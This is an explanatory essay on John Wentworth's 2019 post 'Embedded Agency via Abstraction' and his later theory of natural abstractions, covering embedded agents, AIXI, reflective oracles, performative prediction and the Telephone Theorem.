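# John Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" and the theory of abstraction that grew from it

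## Agents that are smaller than the world they model

John Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) is an essay in the theory of rational agents about embedded agents, which are physical parts of the world they model and act on, and are smaller than that world. People and robots are embedded agents. Most mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe an agent that stands outside its world and can hold a complete model of it. Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), argued that the difficulties of embedded agents come down mostly to the question of which information a small model can leave out and still give reliable predictions.

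Wentworth took the problem from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They first released it as a series of posts in 2018, followed with a paper early in 2019, and substantially revised every version in August 2020.

### Outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She isn't given a function from choices to results, because her choice is itself a fact about that world. She is made of the same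 stuff as everything around her, and she is too small to store an accurate, detailed picture of the world.

Existing theory handles Alexei well. The standard example is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it does not appear among the environments it considers. If the world contains a second agent of the same kind, the true environment therefore falls outside AIXI's hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out.

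Theorists have partly repaired this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and review several attempts to make it part of the world it models. They think highly of one that uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. It randomises its answer wherever a definite one would produce a contradiction. An AIXI with such an oracle is among the things it can model. However, it still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a serious limitation of the approach, and its main one.

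So the repair does not address the agent's size, which was a large part of the original complaint. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rationality by constructing an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They do not object that nobody could run AIXI, and a theorist can still learn a good deal from such a model.

Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into four problems, which they insist are entangled. Decision theory, in their sense, is the problem of comparing actions when the agent's own choice is a fact about the world and only one of the actions will happen. Embedded world-models is the problem of modelling a world that contains the agent and is too large to fit inside it. Robust delegation is the problem of building or becoming a more intelligent successor without losing the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts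 from working against the whole.

In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the series, Garrabrant described the work as a repackaging of problems MIRI already had. The series recast an earlier list of things MIRI wished it understood about aligning AI as one central mystery, with several aspects that nobody understands. Wentworth went further in unifying these problems and looked for a single technical question underlying them.

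### What size alone rules out

Recording the state of a panel of 300 on/off switches takes 300 bits, less than a line of text. The ideal reasoner of standard theory needs far more space, because it starts with a probability for every possible arrangement of the switches and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. There are 2^300 arrangements, or about 2 × 10^90, and physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10^80. No physical agent could store that many probabilities, even for a world as simple as a switch panel.

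An agent short of space might keep only the number of switches that are on. That count has 301 possible values, from 0 to 300, and a table of their probabilities fits on a few sheets of paper. The agent can then say how many switches are on, or whether more than half are. It cannot say whether switch 17 is on, unless the count is 0 or 300. If 240 are on and nothing distinguishes one switch from another, it can only say that switch 17 is 80 percent likely to be on. If it instead kept only the state of switch 17, a single bit, it could say almost nothing about the total. The better choice depends on which questions the agent will need to answer.

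The argument from size has exceptions. If one lever moves all 300 switches together, a single bit describes the panel perfectly. Wentworth grants that symmetry in a system can allow this kind of lossless compression, but he doubts that it helps with most real systems, such as the full microscopic state of the streets of New York. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent smaller than the universe might hold the exact laws of physics and the exact starting conditions in memory, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. It would still have to reason with approximations.

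The problem is worse when the agent is part of the world, because a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the whole agent, including the model itself. The self-model would then be as big as the agent. The agent therefore needs what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which include tables and chairs but not atoms. They say that standard probabilistic reasoning does not explain very well how such models relate to more detailed ones.

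### The 2019 definition of abstraction

Wentworth's essay appeared on 26 August 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where he posts as johnswentworth. It opens by claiming that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that if someone solves abstraction, solutions to the rest "will probably just drop out naturally". Wentworth adds that he is explaining the intuition behind this belief, not trying to prove it mathematically. The considerations about size support only part of the claim. They make a strong case that an embedded world-model must leave things out, but it is much less obvious why decision theory or delegation should also depend on what a model leaves out, and the essay needs further argument for those.

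Several terms from the essay are used throughout the subject. The territory, or low-level model, is the detailed system that someone wants to model. The map, or high-level model, is a smaller model of the territory that leaves information out. A query is a question about the territory that the map is meant to answer, usually with a probability. Abstraction means throwing away information about a system while keeping reliable answers to some set of queries.

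Wentworth's clearest example is a gas in a box. The gas has an enormous number of particles, each with its own position and velocity. Physicists discard nearly all of this information and keep a few summary figures, such as the number of particles and their average energy. Those figures and the volume of the box are enough to predict the pressure very precisely. For a simple gas, the pressure is two thirds of the particles' total kinetic energy divided by the volume, regardless of where each particle is.

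His second example is a logic gate on a computer chip. Engineers arrange transistors and wires to form, say, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. They then ignore the electronics and reason about zeros and ones. A wire counts as zero whether it carries 0.01 or 0.02 volts. Noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output, which the abstract description doesn't predict.

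A street map of New York omits potholes, water mains, building fronts and the width of the streets. A reader can still find the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum by measuring between the two symbols and applying the scale, but would need another map to find where to dig for a water main.

The gate and the street map are both slightly wrong some of the time, and Wentworth treats this as normal for abstractions. Mathematics and programming do have exact abstractions. For example, "n + n = 2n" drops the value of n and loses nothing that matters for the sum. He considers these unusual cases in which the fuzziness happens to be zero. The word "tennis" is more typical. It lets a friend predict a good deal about someone's afternoon, although some activities are only sort of tennis. A theory restricted to exact cases would miss most of what an embedded agent has to work with.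 The only field Wentworth knew of that measured fuzzy abstractions was statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, especially as the physicist E. T. Jaynes had reformulated it.

The definition is permissive because any summary is an abstraction for some set of queries. For example, a summary that records only whether an odd or even number of switches are on can still answer that one query. Nearly all the work is therefore in finding which useful sets of queries a much smaller map can answer. Wentworth defined abstraction by queries alone in 2019. His 2020 posts introduced the idea that a good abstraction keeps the information that is relevant to things far away.

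### Terms from probability and causal modelling

Two variables A and B are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable C when this holds for someone who already knows C. In symbols, this is P(A | B, C) = P(A | C), where the bar means "given". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an older phrase for this, that C "screens off" B from A. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm. If air pressure accounts for the whole connection, someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

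Conditional independence makes models much smaller. Suppose the 300 switches control the lights in an office block, and each switch is independent of the others once one knows whether it is day or night. A complete probabilistic model then needs one number for the chance that it is night and two for each switch, one for day and one for night. The total is 601 numbers instead of 2 × 10^90.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A switch equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is on 99 percent of the time has about 0.08 bits, since a guess of "on" is nearly always right. If all 300 switches are independent and evenly balanced, the panel has 300 bits.

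The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. For the evenly balanced panel, the count of switched-on switches has an entropy of only about 5.2 bits, because totals far from 150 are so rare. Learning the count therefore removes about 5.2 of the panel's 300 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between the count and switch 17 is about 0.0024 bits, so the count is a poor guide to any single switch.

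All of these quantities concern what an agent can infer from an observation. An agent also needs to know what would happen if it changed something, and for that it needs a causal model, which can be used for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a gas grill. In the model, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. To represent setting the flame to low from outside, one replaces the equation for the flame with "low" and leaves every other equation alone. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was. Someone who instead saw a low flame, with the igniter pressed and the gas connected, would conclude that the knob was on low.

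Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether people respect this distinction. In one of their causal models, a substance P in animals' blood raises the levels of two others, H and X, and X raises the level of a fourth, S. P is high in half of the animals. If an observer finds that H is high, P must be high, and so must S. If an experimenter injects H, its level is not evidence about P, and the chance that S is high stays at 50 percent. Across four experiments, participants who had learned only from observation still gave different predictions for the two situations.

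The distinction between conditioning on an action and intervening on it is hard to avoid for an agent that can predict its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is certain it will not take some action A. The probability of A is then 0, so the probability of any result given A is 0/0, which is undefined. In a causal model that includes the action as a variable, setting that variable to A still yields a prediction, because the intervention overrides whatever would have made the agent act differently.

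## How the 2019 post turns problems of agency into problems about maps

For each of Demski and Garrabrant's four problems, Wentworth asks what a theory of maps would have to provide. He starts with world-models because an embedded agent does all its planning with a map smaller than the territory.

### Six questions about ordinary maps

Before it deals with agents at all, Wentworth argues, a theory of abstraction should answer six questions:

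1. Which queries can a given map-making process support? Someone who watches a cartographer at work should be able to say what the finished street map will be good for.
2. How do queries translate between map and territory, as distances do through the scale of a street map?
3. Which classes of queries about a territory can a much smaller map answer? Plants with bark and branches usually have leaves as well, so the concept "tree" gives reliable answers about plants that nobody has examined.
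4. What is the smallest map that answers a given class of queries?
5. Which territories could a given map represent?
6. How can someone combine maps that answer different queries, such as a street map and a map of the water mains?

Some questions about maps are easy to answer for a panel of 300 on/off switches. The smallest map that shows whether more than half the switches are on is a single bit. A map that records only that 240 switches are on could represent any of about 9 × 10^63 panels. It is much harder to say which classes of queries allow a small map. In the panel example, someone has already chosen the queries, but an agent in the world has to discover that "tree" is a concept worth having.

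Wentworth thinks these questions bear on several known difficulties with world-models. In an "ontological crisis", for instance, an agent adopts a better model of the world and finds that its goals refer to things the new model does not contain. It then has to translate queries between the two maps. Another difficulty, the grain-of-truth problem, arises because the usual guarantees for learning require the agent to have given the true world some probability from the start, and an agent smaller than the world may be unable to represent that world. It may be enough for the agent's map to be right about one class of queries, but this would have to be proved as part of a theory of abstraction.

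### Predictions that change what they predict

The biggest barrier, in Wentworth's view, is a territory that contains the map and can react to it. He imagines a troll in New York's department of transportation who checks Google's traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. Drivers can also make the map wrong without any malice. Suppose 1,000 drivers follow the map in choosing between two equally good routes. Whichever route the map shows as clear, all 1,000 take it and jam it. If the mapmakers instead assign each driver a route by coin toss, each route gets 500 cars, give or take about 16. A forecast of equal traffic then comes true, and no driver would gain by being the only one to switch, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

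Wentworth concludes that randomisation has a natural role in self-referential maps, meaning maps of a territory that contains the map itself. But he admits that he has not defined the game, since a player needs something to maximise and it isn't obvious what that is for a map. He expects the theory of ordinary maps to establish what makes a map good, and that standard could then serve as the objective when the map affects the territory. The theory should also describe map-making processes in general, which an agent will need to recognise if the world it models contains maps. For both reasons, he would work on abstraction before embedded agency.

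Machine-learning researchers study the same situation as performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines this as prediction that can change reality, and often the part of reality being predicted. Some of the results provide a partial test of Wentworth's expectation. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. The usual standard for probability forecasts is calibration, which means that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should happen. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can efficiently achieve a form of calibration however the forecasts influence the outcomes, provided that the outcomes stay within a bounded range and the forecaster is free to randomise.

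Suppose the troll closes a road whenever the published chance of closure is below 50 percent, and otherwise leaves it open. Any fixed forecast is badly wrong. But if the forecaster picks at random between 49 and 50 percent, the troll closes the road about half the time, and a test too coarse to distinguish 49 from 50 percent detects no error.

So a self-referential map can still meet a standard for ordinary maps, but the standard no longer identifies a good map. Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the largest average error of all the available ones. Suppose, for example, that a bank's customers panic with exactly the probability that a newspaper publishes. Every forecast is then calibrated. A forecast of 50 percent is as uninformative as possible, while forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are both always right, but the 100 percent forecast ruins the bank. Because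 those two are equally accurate, the rules for self-referential maps would have to take into account which outcomes people want, and none of Wentworth's six questions is about that.

Demski made a similar point in a reply under Wentworth's post. He wrote that mapmakers must consider a map's effect on the territory to avoid catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies, but he did not think this especially important for Wentworth's argument. The bank example suggests that it matters more than he thought, because it concerns the rules that the theory of ordinary maps was supposed to provide.

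### What a decision requires of a map

An agent deciding whether to drop an apple on a table has to work out what would happen if it did, even if it can read its own program and see that it will not drop the apple. Wentworth draws three requirements from this. The map and the territory must both be causal models. Counterfactuals on the map must correspond to counterfactuals on the territory, so that setting a variable on the map matches some real change. And the agent must recognise its own computation on the map, so that it knows which variables its choice will set.

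Maps that predict well but break the rule about matching counterfactuals are easy to find. Suppose switch 17 on the panel sounds a fire alarm and the other 299 control identical lights. The number of switches that are on then predicts the electricity bill well. But "set the number to 150" could mean many different changes to the panel, some of which set off the alarm.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example in which the size of the map depends on whether it has to support choices. The world contains one hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit by a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. A model that predicts the readings after any possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because "hold" can be repeated without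 limit and each new reading can shift the probability that the bit is 1. Suppose instead that a simple controller chooses the actions and never holds more than twice before it resets. It gets at most three readings of the same bit, so only a few different beliefs can arise, and a model with finitely many states can predict everything that the controller and the world do together. That model cannot predict what would happen after ten holds. An agent that built its map only by watching its own behaviour could therefore end up with a small, accurate map that is no use for considering a change of behaviour.

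In 2019 Wentworth left open how an agent should treat copies of itself, which he considered a question for decision theory that a theory of abstraction need not settle first. He returned to it in April 2020 in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. The post begins with two copies of a program that are both fully informed of the situation and whose choices jointly determine the result. Under functional decision theory, an existing proposal, each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth looked for another way to reach a similar conclusion.

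Wentworth proposed that calling a program an agent is itself an abstraction. It keeps the fact that the output maximises some objective and discards the loops and arithmetic behind it. By this time he was using a newer definition, under which an abstraction is valid only if the details it discards from separate parts of the world are independent, given what it keeps. When a program has two copies, drawing a box around one and calling it an agent discards details identical to those of the other, so the abstraction fails. Drawing the box around both copies and their source code avoids this. The theorist can then ask when it is valid to describe a system as an agent, rather than what the agent should do. The approach also gives an agent a reason to randomise, since random choices can make the details of one copy independent of those of the other.

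Wentworth listed two "huge glaring holes" in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. The first is that the result depends only on what the two copies output, so it is unclear why either should care that their inner workings are correlated. He had no good answer and called this "kind of embarrassing". The second concerns programs that arrive at the same behaviour independently. Their choices may be as closely matched as those of copies, but his argument does not put them in one box because they share no details. Given these serious holes, the post restates a puzzle about copies as a question about abstraction but doesn't solve it.

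### Maps of map-makers

An agent that wants to improve itself has to think about the process that makes its maps. A traffic office considering new sensors, for instance, must predict how they would change its maps, using only the maps it has now. Wentworth calls this "hard mode" and splits the work into two levels. Theorists would first build a theory of abstraction between causal models, including maps that contain themselves. They could then use it to ask what would happen if the agent changed its map-making process. The agent's goals make this harder because they are stated in terms of the old map. The agent needs some assurance that its goals will mean the same thing on the new map, and that they made sense in the territory to begin with.

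Wentworth concedes that some problems of self-improvement aren't about abstraction. An agent might rewrite its code to run faster without changing any output, or might revise its own decision theory. His impression is that such problems are usually easier, but he doesn't argue for it. Revising a decision theory is a large exception, since a mistake could affect everything the agent does afterwards.

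The problem of subsystems adds two requirements. If parts of an agent may have goals of their own, a map has to represent those parts instead of treating the agent as a sealed box with inputs and outputs. It has to describe them, including the map-making, as ordinary causes and effects that a computer could calculate. Wentworth says this rules out oracles and existence proofs that don't show how to construct the thing. The agent also needs algorithms that can find other map-makers in the territory. He considers this a key requirement for AI alignment in general, because a system meant to serve human values has to identify the humans before it can work out what they value.

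A commenter asked whether a video camera counts as a map-maker. Wentworth replied that the map-maker is the entire chain of causes that makes the map match the territory, including the light source and whatever later interprets the recording. Another commenter doubted that agents have clear edges, and asked whether a knee reflex or a bedroom arranged to encourage reading is part of the agent. Wentworth answered that the edge can move. On the output side, the agent includes whatever it assumes it controls when it plans, so a driver might count the car as part of the agent. These answers are sensible, but they make the recognition problem harder, because an algorithm would have to find things whose boundaries depend on the purpose.

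### The replies to the essay

Demski's main worry was that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. A driver who gives a road a 50 percent chance of being closed lacks information, but a mapmaker who lacks none may still toss a coin to choose a forecast, because any definite forecast would make itself false. In his replies under Wentworth's essay, Demski suggested that these two sorts of probability might be fundamentally different, and that abstraction might likewise differ between ordinary maps and maps that refer to themselves. Someone who studied only ordinary maps could then settle on simplifications that fail when a map refers to itself. Demski thought it possible to find the right notion of abstraction from ordinary maps alone, but expected self-reference to give more guidance.

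Wentworth was more confident that beliefs would still look like probabilities, under some interpretation that covers both sorts. He offered a puzzle in which randomness appears without any self-reference. An agent rolls two dice, sees the result, and must then forget the total while remembering as much else as it can. If it rolled a 3 and a 5, then in the solution that he and a commenter agreed on, it keeps (3, 5) as the only possibility with a total of 8 and adds one randomly chosen pair for every other total from 2 to 12. It then gives each pair the usual probability of its total, which is 5/36 for a total of 8. The added pairs have to be random because the true pair would stand out if the others were always the same. So throwing away information can require an agent to randomise its beliefs. This makes Wentworth's hope more plausible, though it does not show that the mapmaker's coin toss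 is the same kind of randomness.

Demski also argued that theorists should study agents as things that learn over time. A limited reasoner has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so theorists can't expect any single decision to be right, only that its decisions improve. Equilibrium analysis describes where players might settle, but a real reasoner has to find its way there. In performative prediction, at least, it can do so by learning. Forecasters in this setting keep learning from data that their own forecasts have influenced, as happens with traffic. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if such a forecaster's average loss per round falls to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, the forecasts become stable, meaning that no other available model would do better on the data they produce.

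Wentworth wanted to begin with "one-shot" agency, in which a system takes in data, computes, and outputs a decision aimed at a goal. His example was a cat. People knew that cats pursue goals, and knew some of what cats want, long before anyone knew about the evolution that produced them. He agreed that learning and delegation were central in the long run, but did not expect significant progress on them until someone understood the one-shot case. Demski replied under the post that cats do not get everything right the first time. He added that theorists had already given the static picture far more attention, so the easier discoveries were probably elsewhere. But he granted that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems, and encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

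Much of this is a disagreement about what to work on first. The example of the cat shows that people can recognise an agent and predict what it will do without knowing its history. But Demski doubted that people could say what would make a particular decision by a cat a good one, given how little a cat can work out, and the example doesn't show that they could.

Another commenter raised the problem of how much computation it takes to find a good map. Game theorists have studied abstraction in games where players cannot see everything, such as poker. They typically find that computing a near-optimal abstraction is at least as hard as computing a near-optimal solution to the full game. Wentworth said this sounded relevant and that he would look into it. The problem is most serious in the search for the smallest map, since an agent that could complete the search might not need the map. A map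 that takes a lot of computation to find can still be worthwhile if the agent uses it many times, and a rough map may take little. A theory for embedded agents would therefore need to account for the computation used to make a map as well as the map's size.

### Self-reference without a theory of abstraction

Other theorists have worked on self-reference directly, mostly with reflective oracles, which let a version of AIXI model others of its own kind. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a machine much like Wentworth's troll. It queries the oracle about which of two symbols it is more likely to print, then prints the other one. Any reflective oracle must answer with a fair coin toss. The machine then prints each symbol half the time, so the oracle's answer is not false.

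Wyeth and colleagues used this device to solve the grain-of-truth problem for players of a game. Each player needs to give some probability to the strategies that the others use, while the others reason about that player in the same way. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class. They also showed that players can learn to play well by drawing a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acting on it for a while, and then drawing again. In any computable game, the chance that a player is within a small margin of the best response approaches 100 percent. The players don't need to know the rules at the start, or even that there are other players.

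They did all this without a theory of abstraction. The strategies can depend on a player's entire history, and no player has to leave anything out. The construction does use an oracle, which Wentworth had ruled out and Demski called "basically unrealistic". That objection is now weaker than it might seem, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that settle on the right answers, although there is never a way to tell how close they are. A remaining weakness is that all the players must share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people.

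*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the oracle with a predictor that can reason about worlds containing other users of the same predictor. Its agents predict their own actions along with their observations, which gives them a way to deal with copies of themselves. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, so it can justify cooperating. The same reasoning applies to agents that came to resemble each other independently, a case that Wentworth's 2020 proposal did not cover. But the agent conditions on its action, whereas Wentworth's would intervene on a causal model, so it cooperates without meeting his requirements for decisions.

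These results count against the claim that progress on self-reference has to wait for a theory of ordinary maps, but they do not address the limit on size that Wentworth started from. Agents with reflective oracles have unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how these agents would handle repeated self-improvement.

The closest link between the two lines of work is a result about predictors that learn partial rules. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The rule is a map that can answer only half the queries. The standard ideal predictor, which weighs every program by its length, can fail to learn the rule if an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits. Kusum proves that a predictor with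 a reflective oracle does learn it. The proof compares this predictor with a second one that follows the rule on even bits and copies the first one's forecasts on odd bits. The oracle lets the first predictor include the second among its hypotheses, and the first can never do much worse than any hypothesis it includes. Since the two differ only on the even bits, the first predictor's forecasts there must approach the rule. For any such partial rule, the expected sum of the predictor's squared errors on the bits the rule determines is at most about 0.35 × (K + C), where K is the length of the rule in bits and C is a constant.

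Here a theory of self-reference came first and partial maps followed from it, the reverse of the order Wentworth recommended. But the predictor is no smaller after learning the rule, because it still weighs every program that can consult the oracle. An embedded agent, by contrast, would have to manage with little more than the rule.

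## Abstraction as the information that matters far away

The 2019 essay did not explain how to find the sets of queries that a small map can answer. Wentworth worked on this over the following months, mostly in a series of posts titled *Abstraction 2020*, and came to think that the useful queries are the ones about things far away.

### Queries chosen after the fact

In *What is Abstraction?* (December 2019), Wentworth turned his informal definition into a formula. For a detailed model M and a set of queries Q, the smallest map that can answer the queries keeps exactly P[Q|M], the probability of each query given M. A map can merge two states of the territory without getting any query wrong if and only if every query has the same probability in both states.

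A full table of these probabilities would usually be enormous, but it often has a compact equivalent. When the queries are about large-scale measurements of a gas, the usual few summary figures contain the same information as the whole table.

The formula works if someone supplies the queries. For the street map and the word "tennis", Wentworth had no independent list of queries, so he let Q be every statement whose probability changes when someone learns what the map contains. He admitted that this was "cheating", because it makes anything a map of anything. A brick from a Manhattan office block would be a map of Manhattan for queries about whatever the brick reveals. Checking which queries a map gets right is also impractical, because an agent would have to answer them in the detailed model, which is too big for it to hold.

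One commenter doubted that the right queries could be independent of an agent's goals. Someone who wants to produce DNA strings whose MD5 hash is a prime number, for example, would find it very useful to know which strings qualify, but hardly anyone else would care. (MD5 is a procedure that scrambles any text into a number of fixed length.) Wentworth agreed but thought the point less important than it looks, because some information serves far more goals than other information. A DNA string's sequence, for instance, is useful for almost anything one might do with DNA. He had already suggested in the post that territories have "natural abstractions", large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. He still needed a way to find such a set without going through the queries one by one.

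### The definition by distance

He proposed one in March 2020, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Let X be the part of the world to summarise and Y anything far from it. Between them lie other variables, Z, which carry all the influence of X on Y and add noise on the way. The noise wipes out most of the detail in X. A good summary f(X) keeps whatever gets through:

P[Y|X] = P[Y|f(X)] for every Y outside X and Z.

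Someone who knows only the summary can then predict distant things as well as someone who knows everything about X. This deals with the circularity, because the queries now include every question about distant variables, and the mapmaker can't choose them afterwards to suit the map. The brick fails the test because Manhattan affects distant places in many ways that the brick does not record. Someone still has to decide what counts as nearby, but that leaves much less freedom than choosing every query. Wentworth left the decision to the application, where "near" might refer to space, time or the links in a causal model.

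Astronomers who predict the Sun's path treat other stars as points. They keep each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass, and ignore how its mass is distributed. A lopsided shape in a Sun-sized star as far away as the Sun's nearest neighbour would change its pull by less than one part in 10^15. Similarly, when someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor matter only within a few microns, and the monitor shows a 7 regardless of them.

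The definition averages over whatever is nearby, so it can miss information that matters only in combination. Suppose a distant lamp lights only when two neighbouring switches differ, and each switch is on half the time. Knowing the state of only one switch gives no information about the lamp. A summary of that switch alone can therefore discard its state, even though the two switches together determine whether the lamp is lit. A mapmaker would notice this only by treating the pair as a single X.

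The definition also extends to a whole system. Divide the system into parts X₁, X₂ and so on, and give each part its own summary. Any group of parts that are all far from one another should then be independent given their summaries:

P[X₁, …, Xₖ | f₁(X₁), …, fₖ(Xₖ)] = P[X₁ | f₁(X₁)] × … × P[Xₖ | fₖ(Xₖ)].

For two parts, this follows quickly from the original condition. Given the summary of X₁, the remaining details of X₁ give no further information about X₂, and so none about the details of X₂. This requirement failed when Wentworth tried to draw a box around one of two identical programs.

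As with the lights in the office block, this independence makes the model much smaller. Ten widely separated circuits with 256 possible states each would need a table of about 10^24 probabilities. If the circuits are independent given a one-bit summary of each, about 3,600 numbers are enough.

Wentworth added a causal form of the definition for planning. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can decide to reach the highway by noon and work out the streets later. That is safe if every way of reaching the highway by noon has the same effect on the rest of the trip. In general, all settings of X with the same summary should have the same distant effects. Wentworth considered this too strict for many physical systems. Fluid dynamics, for example, isn't expected to work if someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it. In a weaker version, X is set to a random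 choice among the detailed states that fit the summary. In the earlier panel where switch 17 sounds a fire alarm, "set the number of switches to 150" fails the strict test, but the weaker version gives it a definite meaning that includes a 50 percent chance of an alarm.

### Two bits on a noisy chain

An invented example shows how distance determines which information is worth keeping. Let X consist of two fair bits, a signal and a detail. Each machine in a long row copies both bits from the machine before it. At every step the signal flips with probability 0.001 and the detail with probability 0.2. If a bit flips with probability p at each step, then after n steps the copy is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2p)^n)/2. The information that survives, in bits, is 1 minus the binary entropy of that probability.

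| Steps | Bits left about the signal | Bits left about the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.56 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

f(X) can be the signal alone if we want to predict what happens ten steps away. Knowing that the detail bit is 1 raises the probability that its tenth copy is also 1 from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent.

The equation in Wentworth's definition does not quite hold here, because 50.3 is not 50. Satisfying it exactly would require the summary to keep both bits at every finite distance. A modeller has to decide how large an error to accept, but the 2020 formula includes no tolerance. After 1,000 steps the signal itself is nearly useless, since its copy matches the original only about 57 percent of the time.

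### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and little of it usually reaches the end. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth modelled the whole physical world this way. The original message M₀ might be the state of a hot toaster, and the later messages M₁, M₂, … would be the states of successive layers of air around it. Nothing from the toaster may reach the next layer without passing through the current one. If a player in the game wrote the message down, the paper would therefore count as part of every later layer until someone read it.

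The theorem concerns how much the nth message reveals about the original, as measured by the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ). The argument has four steps:

1. Each message depends on the original only through the message before it, so passing it on can't add information about the original. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information can't go below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must settle towards some limit, provided that it was finite to begin with.
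4. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing.

Wentworth then derived a condition that any step must meet if it loses no information. Someone who has seen both Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ can ignore Mₙ₊₁ when guessing the original message M₀, because it adds nothing to Mₙ. If the step lost no information, they can guess just as well from Mₙ₊₁ alone. Both guesses must therefore agree, so P[M₀|Mₙ] = P[M₀|Mₙ₊₁] for any two messages that can occur together. This means one can compute the same quantity from either message and get exactly the same result, which Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint. In the game, the length of the message can carry information without loss if every player preserves it exactly.

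In *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's theory, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved that the probabilities P[M₀|Mₙ] converge as n grows, meaning that a noticeable difference from their limit becomes less and less likely.

Wentworth concluded that information over long distances is either conserved perfectly or eventually lost. For a sealed box of gas, the messages are snapshots of the molecules at successive times. Collisions magnify tiny quantum uncertainties until the early positions and velocities no longer help with prediction. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay fixed, and physicists already use these quantities to describe a gas. The result also suggested a practical way to find abstractions, since searching for quantities that neighbouring layers share is easier than calculating probabilities across a large system.

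"Perfectly" needs a qualification, which Wentworth called "the big loophole". Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. No individual length is passed on exactly, but the typical error in a generation's average length stays within 1 millimetre of the original, even after many generations. With only one string per generation, the typical error would be 10 millimetres after 100 generations. Doubling helps because errors in a large batch mostly cancel, so the average changes less and less from one generation to the next. The constraint becomes exact only in the limit. Wentworth later based his definition of abstraction on information that appears in many places at once.

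A commenter on the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", which is a fair description of the proof. The probabilities P[M₀|Mₙ] are obviously all one needs from Mₙ to guess M₀, and a loss of information that can't continue forever must die away. The difficult part is finding out which quantities a particular system conserves, which requires studying that system.

The same commenter noted that the theorem concerns guessing a fixed original from increasingly distant messages, whereas an agent usually wants to predict distant things from something nearby. Part of this gap is easy to close. If two originals lead to the same predictions for layer 10, they lead to the same predictions for every later layer, because all their influence passes through layer 10. A summary of the original therefore never needs more detail as the distance grows, but it may not get small. If every player repeats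 every message perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the summary is the entire message.

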